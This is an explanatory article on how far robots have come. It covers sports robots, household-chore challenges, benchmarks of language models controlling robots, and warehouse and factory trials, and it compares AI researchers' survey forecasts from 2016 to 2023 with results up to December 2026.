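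Sony AI, the electronics company's research division, tested its table tennis robot, Ace, against five elite players and two professionals in April 2025. Players counted as elite if they had more than ten years' experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). Licensed umpires refereed the matches under international rules. Ace beat three of the five elite players. It lost to both professionals but took one game from one of them. Against the elite players, Ace won 16 points directly from its serve, while they won eight from theirs.

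Sony AI then improved the robot, which played more professionals in best-of-three matches between February and April 2026. *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (Sony AI, 2026) gives the results.

| Opponent | Tour | Best world ranking | External umpires | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | Women's | 5 | Yes | 100% |
| Kihara | Women's | 13 | Yes | 100% |
| Shiomi | Women's | 32 | No | 75%, then 100% three weeks later |
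| Nagao | Women's | 195 | No | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | Men's | 99 | Yes | 33% |
| Okano | Men's | 179 | No | 100% |
| Igarashi | Men's | 211 | Yes | 50% |
| Ono | Men's | 296 | No | 0% |

Ace could clearly beat professionals by then, but its level is harder to determine. Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic team silver medals, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Its results against women are consistent with her guess, but her estimate for men looks generous, since Ace lost all its matches against a man who had never ranked above 296th and most of its matches against one who peaked at 99th.

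The conditions may have helped the robot. All eight professionals were new to Ace, and Hirano found it hard to play an opponent with no visible emotions. Professionals who played it regularly would presumably find its weaknesses. Several games also ended 11–10, so the format seems to have differed slightly from international rules, under which a game tied at 10–10 normally continues until someone leads by two points.

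Ace also sees and reacts in ways that no person can. Nine cameras track the ball's position 200 times a second, while three further camera systems measure its spin up to 700 times a second. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the total delay between sensing and movement at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. During those delays, a ball travelling at 20 m/s would cover:

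robot: 20 m/s × 0.0202 s = 0.4 m

person: 20 m/s × 0.230 s = 4.6 m

A full-size table is 2.74 metres long, so a person has to predict a fast shot from the opponent's movements. Ace can wait to see where the ball is going, and its custom arm, with eight degrees of freedom, still has time to respond. The result is still real, but these advantages meant that Ace did not have to match a professional's anticipation to win.

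Ace learned its rallying strokes entirely in simulation. During training, the neural network that controlled the arm received realistic sensor data, while a second network scored its choices using perfect information available only in the simulator. The first network gradually learned to anticipate the ball from the kind of data it would have in a match.

The developers still needed real matches to correct the simulator. When Ace faced harder smashes, for example, they discovered that their model overestimated air resistance. They used recorded shots from strong opponents to improve the physics for later training. For the 2026 matches they also enlarged the networks, fitted stronger motors and cut more than 4 kg from the robot. Ace could then hit as fast as the professionals but could not produce their most extreme spin.

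### From records to housework

Running and table-tennis robots succeed at tasks with a clear score, in settings that their builders know in advance. A half marathon is always the same length, and table-tennis tables have standard dimensions. Ace's opponents can vary their shots, but they always use the same kind of ball. Simulation suits such tasks because a computer can repeat them many times and measure every attempt.

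Housework has no single score to optimise. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to recognise objects it has never seen, judge how hard to grip each one, and notice when something has gone wrong, all while working around people. Brooks dismissed the half marathon as "a stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American, partly because it involved no interaction with people and gave no evidence that the robots were safe. He argues that people wrongly infer general competence from a single performance. We can reasonably expect a person who runs a half marathon to be able to carry a tray across a room, but we can't infer the same about a robot.

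Preparing a robot to set a record can make it worse at other work. The sprinters were made faster by removing their hands, which are essential for most household tasks. Ace's cameras and arm are similarly specialised. Some parts may still be useful elsewhere, and Honor expects its cooling system and sturdier structures to help industrial robots. These parts improve endurance and hardware, but they don't solve the problem of handling unfamiliar objects.

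The Games also included events closer to useful work than a sprint. In one, robots had 30 minutes to connect charging cables to three vehicles and put the cables back. In another, many robots autonomously printed documents, shredded paper and arranged nameplates. As in the sprint, the tasks in these events were set in advance.

Walter suggests the human decathlon record as the next target and would not be surprised to see an attempt in 2027. If the same robot had to compete in all ten events, its builders could no longer remove its hands to save weight, because it would need them to throw a javelin and hold a vaulting pole. A good score would be better evidence of versatility than another sprint record, but the robot would still be performing ten known tasks in a stadium.

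## Household and factory tasks in tests and in use

The first World Humanoid Robot Games, in 2025, disappointed the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought people cared much more about robots that do chores. He responded that September with *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which set 15 everyday tasks, graded from bronze to gold, and he demonstrated the tasks himself. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to complete a task autonomously within ten times Holson's own time, as shown in an uncut video at normal speed.

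| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, with an easier start) |
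| Fingertips | Roll matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange by hand (unclaimed) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Wash peanut butter off the gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Holson chose tasks just beyond what robots could do at the time. Towels and T-shirts suit robots with simple grippers, because folding them takes little force and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Cameras can also show whether the robot has a good grip. Keys, knives and buttons seemed to need a sense of touch, finer control, or both.

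Robots completed most of the 15 challenges within about three months. Scientific American reported that Holson had expected them to take years, but in the interview Holson gave a shorter timetable. Silver and gold medals would mostly follow within about eight months, and the hardest tasks would take up to a year and a half. Only the dress shirt task had a forecast of three to ten years. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson wrote that the results came about a year and three months earlier than expected. This implies an overrun ratio of roughly 3 months ÷ 18 months, or 0.17, for the tasks that robots completed. The dress shirt medal was still unclaimed then, with years left in its forecast.

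### Under nine hours of practice data

Physical Intelligence won most of the medals. The company develops robot foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how it adapted its latest model, π0.6, to each task. The company collected examples of the task, in most cases under nine hours' worth, and trained the model further on them. Turning a sock inside out took about eight hours of data.

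On average, the adapted models succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The company also adapted a vision-language model trained on images and text but not on robot data. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average. The earlier robot training therefore made a large difference, although the company chose the comparison and had an interest in this result.

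Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, though Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require direct measurements of force. Scientific American's interview explains that cameras close to the fingers can partly replace such sensors. When a knife presses on bread, the bread and the gripper's rubber pads visibly deform, and the model can learn from those changes how hard to push.

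The usual count of 11 tasks is slightly generous. It appears to include peeling an orange, which Physical Intelligence's robot did with a tool and the company did not count as a success. For the key task, Holson wanted a person to drop a keyring into the robot's hand and the robot to find the right key without putting the ring down. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table, and Holson still listed the stricter version as unclaimed. The company also used fixed arms for some tasks meant for mobile robots.

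Holson's second set of tasks includes catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. A cleaning task now requires the robot to leave no ketchup on the counter, because readers complained that a robot could wave a sponge without cleaning anything.

### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Holson's medals reward a single success. Rivière and Denain asked how close robots were to doing such work routinely and placed 14 tasks on their five-stage scale.

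| Stage | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, with severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work reasonably reliably in controlled settings | Sort parcels; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
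| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area or role | Transport a person inside a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Pick varied items in a warehouse; navigate underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, but only one of the 11 handling tasks had. Each rating is for the best robot at that task, so the ratings do not imply that any one machine could do several tasks.

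Robots' record at inserting cables varies with the setting. Robots had inserted four kinds of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. But no one had tested a robot on connecting the cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and the robot's own hand can block its view.

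Robots were much further from being able to assemble furniture. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, could hold planks in position, but a person drove in the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the gripper. Rivière and Denain's definition of the task also required the robot to assemble a model of furniture it had not trained on.

The company Figure showed an uncut hour of video in which its humanoid turned packages so that scanners could read their barcodes. The company claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

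Slow robots can still be useful, because a warehouse robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. Rivière and Denain therefore considered speed a smaller obstacle than transferring skills to new objects and places.

### A thousand chores in simulation

Company demonstrations are hard to compare because each company chooses its own robot, objects and room. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark from Stanford University, gives every entrant the same simulated tasks. Its developers asked people which chores they would most like a robot to do, and built a simulator with 1,000 everyday activities. Each activity has a starting state and a list of goal conditions that a program can check, such as every plate being inside a cabinet and the cabinet being closed.

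In the benchmark's first experiments, published in 2022, a system that learned direct control of the robot's movements completed none of the three activities it attempted. It did better when the researchers gave it ready-made actions such as grasping and placing, which suggests that physical control was a larger obstacle than deciding what to do next.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge used 50 full-length chores. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, 200 per chore, which people had recorded by steering the simulated robot. These came to about 1,200 hours, or some seven minutes per demonstration. Entrants earned partial credit for each run:

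score = goal conditions met ÷ all goal conditions

A robot that puts away three of four plates scores 0.75 for that run, although it has not finished the chore. The winning team adapted an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, and added rules to correct common mistakes. It averaged 0.26 across the 50 chores but completed only about 12% of its runs in full.

That number is probably the origin of the much-repeated statistic that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, which *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) attributes to Stanford's AI Index. If the figure comes from the challenge, it describes simulated robots doing long chores under contest rules, and is little guide to how often a real robot fails to fold a towel. It also predates the rapid gains of late 2026.

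### Language models at the controls

Most of those gains came from general-purpose language models that control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

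The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0 and 57.5 out of 100.

Success varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes, or 35%. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

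Results on physical robots vary just as widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores from an easier test with a real robot arm. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two real arms attempt each of 16 tasks 30 times. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control models, reports on the hardest tasks in a third real-robot test, RoboDojo-RC.

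| Test | Robot | Best language model's result, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Robotics v0.1 (Artificial Analysis) | One real arm | Score of 79 |
| AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 (Artificial Analysis) | Simulated humanoid | 61% of episodes |
| Ember-0 (量子位) | Two real arms | 41.2% of attempts |
| RoboDojo-RC, hardest tasks (Playground) | Real robots | About 10% of tasks |

Anyone who quotes just one of these rows can make robots look nearly competent or nearly useless.

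Scores on Ember-0 are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.6%, and two months later its successor scored 41.2%. Each model made 480 attempts, so chance alone would move either score by only about four percentage points. The successor also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks no AI had managed before. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

Playground found a similar acceleration across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models placed first and second in its ranking, ahead of every model designed only for robots.

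They are still slow and expensive. On the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use. Since roughly nine in ten attempts failed, a single attempt cost much less:

$115 × 0.1 = $11.50

30 minutes × 0.1 = 3 minutes

Fewer failures would therefore cut the cost of a finished task even if nothing else improved. Playground calculated that within a year the best system would complete about nine in ten of these tasks if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the previous two years. The faster trend depends heavily on two models released eight days apart, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. Dedicated robot models were still improving at the slower pace.

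Performance also depends on how a language model controls the robot. Anthropic compared direct control with having the language model supervise a vision-language-action model, a system trained to turn camera images and an instruction straight into arm movements. Supervision worked far better, but the pair still did worse than the trained system alone. Earlier language models lost most of the trained system's advantage when they supervised it, while the best recent ones kept most of it. The strongest supervisors did help with tasks that the trained system could not do by itself.

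### From the picking contest to the warehouse

Warehouse picking is the handling task with the longest record from contest to commercial use. Amazon started its Picking Challenge in 2015 because its warehouses used robots to move shelves but still needed people to take items off them. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 listed products from a shelf holding 25 kinds, including books, toys and pet supplies. The winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten using suction, which avoids having to place fingers around an object.

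In 2016 the winning robot, from Delft University of Technology, picked about 100 items an hour and failed in roughly one attempt in six. A person could pick around 400 items an hour. The last contest, in 2017, was harder because it included products that the teams saw only shortly before their run. An Australian team won with a robot that moved along rails, like a crane, instead of using a jointed arm.

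Amazon presented its Vulcan robot in 2025, ten years after the first contest. Vulcan is a fixed arm with a sense of touch that picks items from fabric storage compartments and restocks them. Rivière and Denain say it performs each operation at close to human speed. Based on interviews with roboticists, they estimate that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

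The difference between those two estimates is large for whoever runs the warehouse. If a robot makes 4,000 picks a day, the number of failures would be:

4,000 × 1% = 40 a day

4,000 × 0.1% = 4 a day

Amazon also made the job easier than the general problem of picking up objects. Vulcan works in an area without people, hardly moves, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Amazon said at launch that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. A robot that can leave the rest to people can be much more reliable on the items it does attempt than one that has to attempt everything.

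The contests therefore picked a useful problem, but they did not lead to a robot that can handle anything. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, is even more specialized. It can apparently work faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right place.

### Trials in car plants and a laundry

Developers are now testing robot foundation models on similar work with less specialised machines. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's July version, which could control a humanoid's whole body. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists its success rates with fingered hands as 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 44% for tying a trash bag. A pair of arms with simple grippers did better, though on different tasks, with 74%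 for general picking and placing and 90% for precise insertion.

In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a successor with better dexterity and reliability. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The July version had scored 32% on a dustpan task with fingered hands, so the 0% for sweeping must refer to a different set-up or an older model. Such percentages are comparable only when the robot, the objects and the rules are the same.

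The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. One model kept track of the job while a second controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

This happened on working production lines, so it is stronger evidence than a laboratory video. But it was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval would be roughly 95% to 97%.

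It is also unclear what counted as one success. If the figure refers to single brackets and a container needs ten, the robot would fill the whole container correctly only about two times in three:

0.96¹⁰ = 0.66

If it refers to full containers, the robot was much better at each bracket than 96%.

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave Robotics robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model worked autonomously 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, a commercial laundry. At that rate, a person would have to help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Another customer's robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or one every 22 seconds. In a statement that Physical Intelligence published, a customer said the newer model improved success rates and meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". These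 robots are in commercial use, but their reliability still depends partly on human help.

### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks are harder than short ones because a robot has more chances to fail. If a task has *n* steps, each with the same probability *p* of success, and failures are independent, then:

chance of completing the task = *p*ⁿ

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
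| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps looks competent in a short video, but it would fail at nearly two-thirds of 20-step chores. A robot can also be quite good at individual steps and still score low on whole chores. If Physical Intelligence's 52% came from tasks of ten equally difficult steps, each step would have succeeded about 94% of the time.

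The same formula helps explain why progress can look sudden. Suppose developers repeatedly halve the error rate on each step, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Success on a 20-step task would rise from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60%. An observer who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no successes at first and then a rapid rise, despite the steady progress.

Error recovery changes these numbers a great deal. Let *r* be the share of failures that the robot notices and can undo, and suppose it gets one more try at each of them, with the same chance of success. The chance of getting past a step becomes:

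*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*

For 20 steps at 95% each:

| Failures the robot can notice and undo | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half | 59% |
| 90% | 86% |
| All | 95% |

Teaching a robot to detect that it has dropped a sock can therefore help as much as making it drop socks less often. Figure's parcel robot occasionally had trouble during the hour it was filmed but recovered without long failures. Another company's robot corrected earphones that it had placed badly in their case.

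A robot can recover from dropping a sock by picking it up, but it cannot undo breaking an egg. Each retry also takes time, which a moving production line may not allow. A robot that failed because it misunderstood the object will probably fail the same way again, so its second attempt may be much less likely to succeed than its first. More attempts of the same kind would not have helped the models that failed 143 times to spread out the T-shirt.

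Failures can be correlated across steps. A robot might complete every step in 19 homes out of 20 and fail every step in the last, perhaps because of the lighting there. Its average success rate per step would be 95%, and it would also complete 95% of its 20-step chores, compared with about 36% if failures were independent.

### A different kitchen

Developers test whether a robot's skills transfer to new homes less often than they film successes. Physical Intelligence has some of the better evidence on transfer. Rivière and Denain report that it trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes, and that in unfamiliar homes the model performed nearly as well as one trained in those homes. In a new home, π0.6 could fold 50 items it had never seen. However, the π0.5 robot often needed more than one attempt to tidy a bedroom, so transferring a skill did not make it reliable.

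Some apparent failures of transfer come from how the task is explained. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* describes a newer Physical Intelligence model that succeeded at an air-fryer task only 5% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task. This takes much less work than collecting new demonstrations, but the model still needed someone to guide it step by step through a complex job, and it could not make toast from a single request.

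A robot can succeed at loading a dishwasher once and still be far from doing it reliably or in a different kitchen. By February 2026, Figure's humanoid could load and unload plates, bowls and glasses, add detergent and start a wash, at about 60% of human speed. It had not handled forks and knives, and the company had not shown it in a different kitchen. In November, Artificial Analysis varied the kitchen between episodes, and the general-purpose models in its test almost never got a dish into the rack. They had only five practice episodes and no training on that robot, so the two results are not a fair comparison of the approaches. But a buyer would want a robot that has Figure's skill, can cope with changes in the kitchen and works reliably every evening.

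Holson told Scientific American that a different table, lamp or sock might make Physical Intelligence's robots fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Holson nevertheless shortened his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six because of the challenge's results.

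## Expert surveys on physical and mental tasks

Holson's new estimate for home robots is one roboticist's opinion. AI Impacts and its academic partners have asked thousands of AI researchers similar questions about both robot tasks and tasks that need no body, such as mathematics and essay writing. The answers can show whether experts misjudge physical tasks differently from mental ones.

### Who answered and how

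Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first of three nearly identical surveys in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts covered the second in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the third in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Survey | People invited | Responses | Response rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% | 32 |
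| June–August 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 32 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 39 |

Each person saw only a few tasks, so the sample for any one task was much smaller. In 2016, folding laundry got forecasts from 30 people, LEGO from 35 and a running race from 28. By 2023 each task had about 250 estimates.

The respondents were experts on machine learning, and many had probably never worked with a robot. This may not have affected their forecasts much. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which the median roboticist expected machines to match people at all work by 2065. Their own respondents gave 2057, a small difference for forecasts that look decades ahead. But that question was about all human work, and the two groups might have disagreed more about specific physical tasks such as laundry.

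A single task again counted as "feasible" if a top laboratory could achieve it within a year. For a whole occupation, such as truck driver, machines had to be able to do the job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not any employer adopted them.

AI Impacts asked every question about dates in two ways. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

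This is not the same as taking the middle answer. Suppose three people put the chance of a robot folding laundry within five years at 90%, 50% and 1%. The middle person's 50% date is five years away, but the average is lower:

(90% + 50% + 1%) ÷ 3 = 47%

The combined forecast would therefore fall slightly later than five years. The method used to combine answers can determine whether a forecast looks highly accurate. In the June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander used median answers and found that the 2016 respondents had expected AI to write good high-school essays in 2023, the year it did. The averaged curve in the original paper gives 2026.

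### Ten forecasts

The table gives the year by which each task had an even chance of being feasible. The 2016 figures come from the averaged curves. For 2022, the exact years are Alexander's medians, because Grace and colleagues published most of that survey's results only as a chart. For 2023, they printed exact figures for the tasks expected to take longest to become feasible, and the order of tasks in their chart limits the range of possible years for the others.

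| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2027 | About 2028–2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2027 | About 2028–2033 |
| Win a 5 km street race on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | About 2028–2033 |
| Wire a new house | Not included | Not included | 2040 |
| Truck driver | 2027 | After 2035 | About 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053 |
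| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2027 | About 2028–2033 |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | Not included | Not included | 2050 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2025 | By 2028 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | 2025 | By 2028 |

(The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, with very hard problems that have known solutions.)

Several of the full descriptions are stricter than these labels. The laundry robot must fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The LEGO robot must use non-specialised hardware and assemble any set, given the pieces and instructions. The running robot must beat the fastest people through city streets. The essay must get past plagiarism detectors. The machine that wires a house would get only a one-sentence description of the job and the same information as an electrician.

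### Strict and generous scores

A strict scorer counts a task as achieved only if a machine has done what the description says. A generous scorer also accepts the core of the task, or evidence that leaves little doubt a leading laboratory could do it. The generous standard is in some ways closer to the surveys, which were about whether tasks were feasible rather than whether a machine had done them. The table compares each result with the first survey that included the task.

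| Task | First forecast | Strict score, December 2026 | Generous score | Overrun ratio, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2022 | Not met, at least 4 years late | 2025, 3 years late | 1.6 |
| LEGO | 2024 | Not met, at least 2 years late | Not met, at least 2 years late | Above 1.2 |
| 5 km race | 2028 | Not met, not yet due | 2026, 2 years early | 0.85 |
| House wiring | 2040 | Not met, not yet due | Not met, not yet due | Above 0.2 |
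| Truck driver | 2027 | Not met, not yet due | Not met, not yet due | Above 0.9 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Not met, not yet due | Not met, not yet due | Above 0.3 |
| Putnam | 2050 | 2026 at the latest, 24 years early | The same | 0.3 or less |
| Unsolved problem | 2050 | 2026, 24 years early | The same | 0.1 |
| Python code | 2024 | 2021, 3 years early | The same | 0.6 |
| Essay | 2026 | 2023, 3 years early | 2022, 4 years early | 0.6 |

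Robots fail the strict laundry test mainly on speed. By 2026 they could fold T-shirts well but took many times as long as a person. The LEGO task is harder to judge without a direct test. In February 2026 robots had severe problems inserting small objects and could do only parts of furniture assembly, so it is very unlikely that one could build an arbitrary LEGO set by December.

No robot has raced the fastest people over 5 km, but the winning robot in Beijing's half marathon averaged 11:57 per 5 km, and the best human runners take about 12:30 to run 5 km. A laboratory could almost certainly build a robot to win such a race within a year, which is all that "feasible" required. A strict scorer could still object that open city streets would be harder than Beijing's closed course.

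Driverless taxis do part of a truck driver's job, but they don't show that a machine can do all of it better and more cheaply. The forecast date for that is still a year away.

The dates for code and essays come from Alexander's grading, and he says such dates are subjective and hard to determine. He counts essays as achieved in 2023 but also writes that AI began to produce them in 2022, which is why there are two scores.

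On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The survey named these problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, as an example. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

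The survey required a solution "without more input from humans", so a strict scorer could dispute whether this one counts. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, some of the crucial input came from people. In November, he and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao described that month. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November. People took part in both proofs, so they count only under the generous standard. The dispute mainly affects who deserves credit, since the forecast was wrong by decades either way.

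The Putnam score is an inference from these results. Contest problems are far easier than famous open ones, so AI had surely reached the level of the best entrants by then. It may have reached that level earlier, in which case the 2016 forecast was off by more than 24 years.

### Hands, running and mathematics

The scores suggest that experts expected machines to master manual tasks too early, and mathematics and running too late. The evidence is by far the strongest for mathematics. In 2016, respondents expected a machine to take 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants, but it took ten at most. In 2023, respondents expected a famous open problem to take 27 years to solve, but it took three.

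Respondents' median forecast for the Putnam moved from about 2050 in the first survey to 2027 in the second, so the 2022 respondents were nearly right about contest mathematics. Forecasts for research mathematics improved less. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected it to take 22 years for AI to routinely choose and prove publishable theorems.

Among the manual tasks, only laundry and LEGO have passed the dates first forecast for them. Both are late, but if early and late were equally likely, two tasks would both be late a quarter of the time. The 2022 survey's forecast for both was 2027, so by that survey neither is late.

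The order of events is more informative than the dates, because it does not depend on whether respondents generally predicted too early or too late. Laundry and LEGO can each be compared with Python code, essays and the Putnam, which makes six pairs. In 2016, respondents expected the physical task first in five of them. Under strict scoring, the mental task came first in all six. The pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than six separate tests would. The 2023 respondents made a similar mistake even after ChatGPT's release, expecting laundry first, then LEGO, then the Putnam.

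Experts thought surgery, house wiring, the Putnam and the unsolved problem were about equally distant, with first forecast dates between 2040 and 2053. By the end of 2026, AI had achieved the two mathematical tasks and neither of the physical ones. None of the four forecasts was due by then, so this comparison is fairer than one limited to forecasts that have come due.

Running is the least certain case. The 2016 forecast was off by about two years under generous scoring, but it is too early to judge under strict scoring. The 2022 forecast was worse, about six years too late.

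### How much the wording matters

Some of these errors are small enough for the wording of the question to explain. In 2016, respondents who named years for given probabilities expected human-level AI about 29% sooner than those who gave probabilities for given years, according to Grace and colleagues' regression. If the same gap applied to every task, with the published figure midway between the two groups, each group would differ from it by a factor of about √0.71, or 0.84. That changes two of the results:

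LEGO, from the more cautious group: 8.4 years ÷ 0.84 = 10 years, or 2026

5 km race, from the less cautious group: 11.8 years × 0.84 = 9.9 years, or 2026

The forecast date for LEGO would then have only just arrived, and the runner would be on time. Laundry would still be behind schedule, with a forecast date of about 2023. The Putnam forecast would move only to about 2044, still 18 years after the event. Wording can therefore explain the errors on LEGO and running, but not the one on mathematics.

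The gap for a single task could be larger. In an example Alexander describes, about sorting images into new categories, respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said 2020, while those asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%. Nobody knows which form of question gives better forecasts, so the researchers weight them equally.

Sampling error is about as large. When Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who named years, the difference for laundry was 0.7 years, with a confidence interval from −3.4 to 4.7. The interval for the Putnam ran from −4.9 to 10.8. Only 30 people answered the laundry question in 2016, so that year's forecast is probably even less precise, and an error of two or three years on a hand task could be noise.

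Ten items are also too few to represent physical and mental work. AI Impacts chose tasks it could describe in a sentence rather than sampling at random from everything people do. The two mathematics items are closely related, since an AI that could do one could probably do the other. If the survey had included climbing stairs or picking goods in a warehouse, the physical half might look better.

Some mental tasks also took longer than experts predicted. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a computer game about knocking down towers, within about three years, but Alexander still counted this as unachieved in 2023.

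### Dates that move with the calendar

Respondents' forecasts mostly moved later as time passed. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. These 18 are apparently the tasks shown in the original paper's main chart. Alexander's medians for all 32 tasks show a similar pattern, with 27 later and five earlier.

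The three exceptions among the 18 seem to be the Putnam, publishable theorems and writing a bestselling novel, none of which needs a robot. The forecasts for laundry, LEGO and running all moved later. Respondents had therefore begun to expect faster progress on some mental work and slower progress on physical work. They were right about mathematics and reasonable about laundry, but wrong about running.

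Alexander suggests that the dates may have moved later because people pick a number of years that sounds sensible and repeat it whenever someone asks. If experts did this, every date would have moved by six years, the time between the surveys, whereas fixed dates would not have moved at all. The median move was three years. Running was forecast to be ten years away in both 2016 and 2022, exactly as expected if experts repeated the same number.

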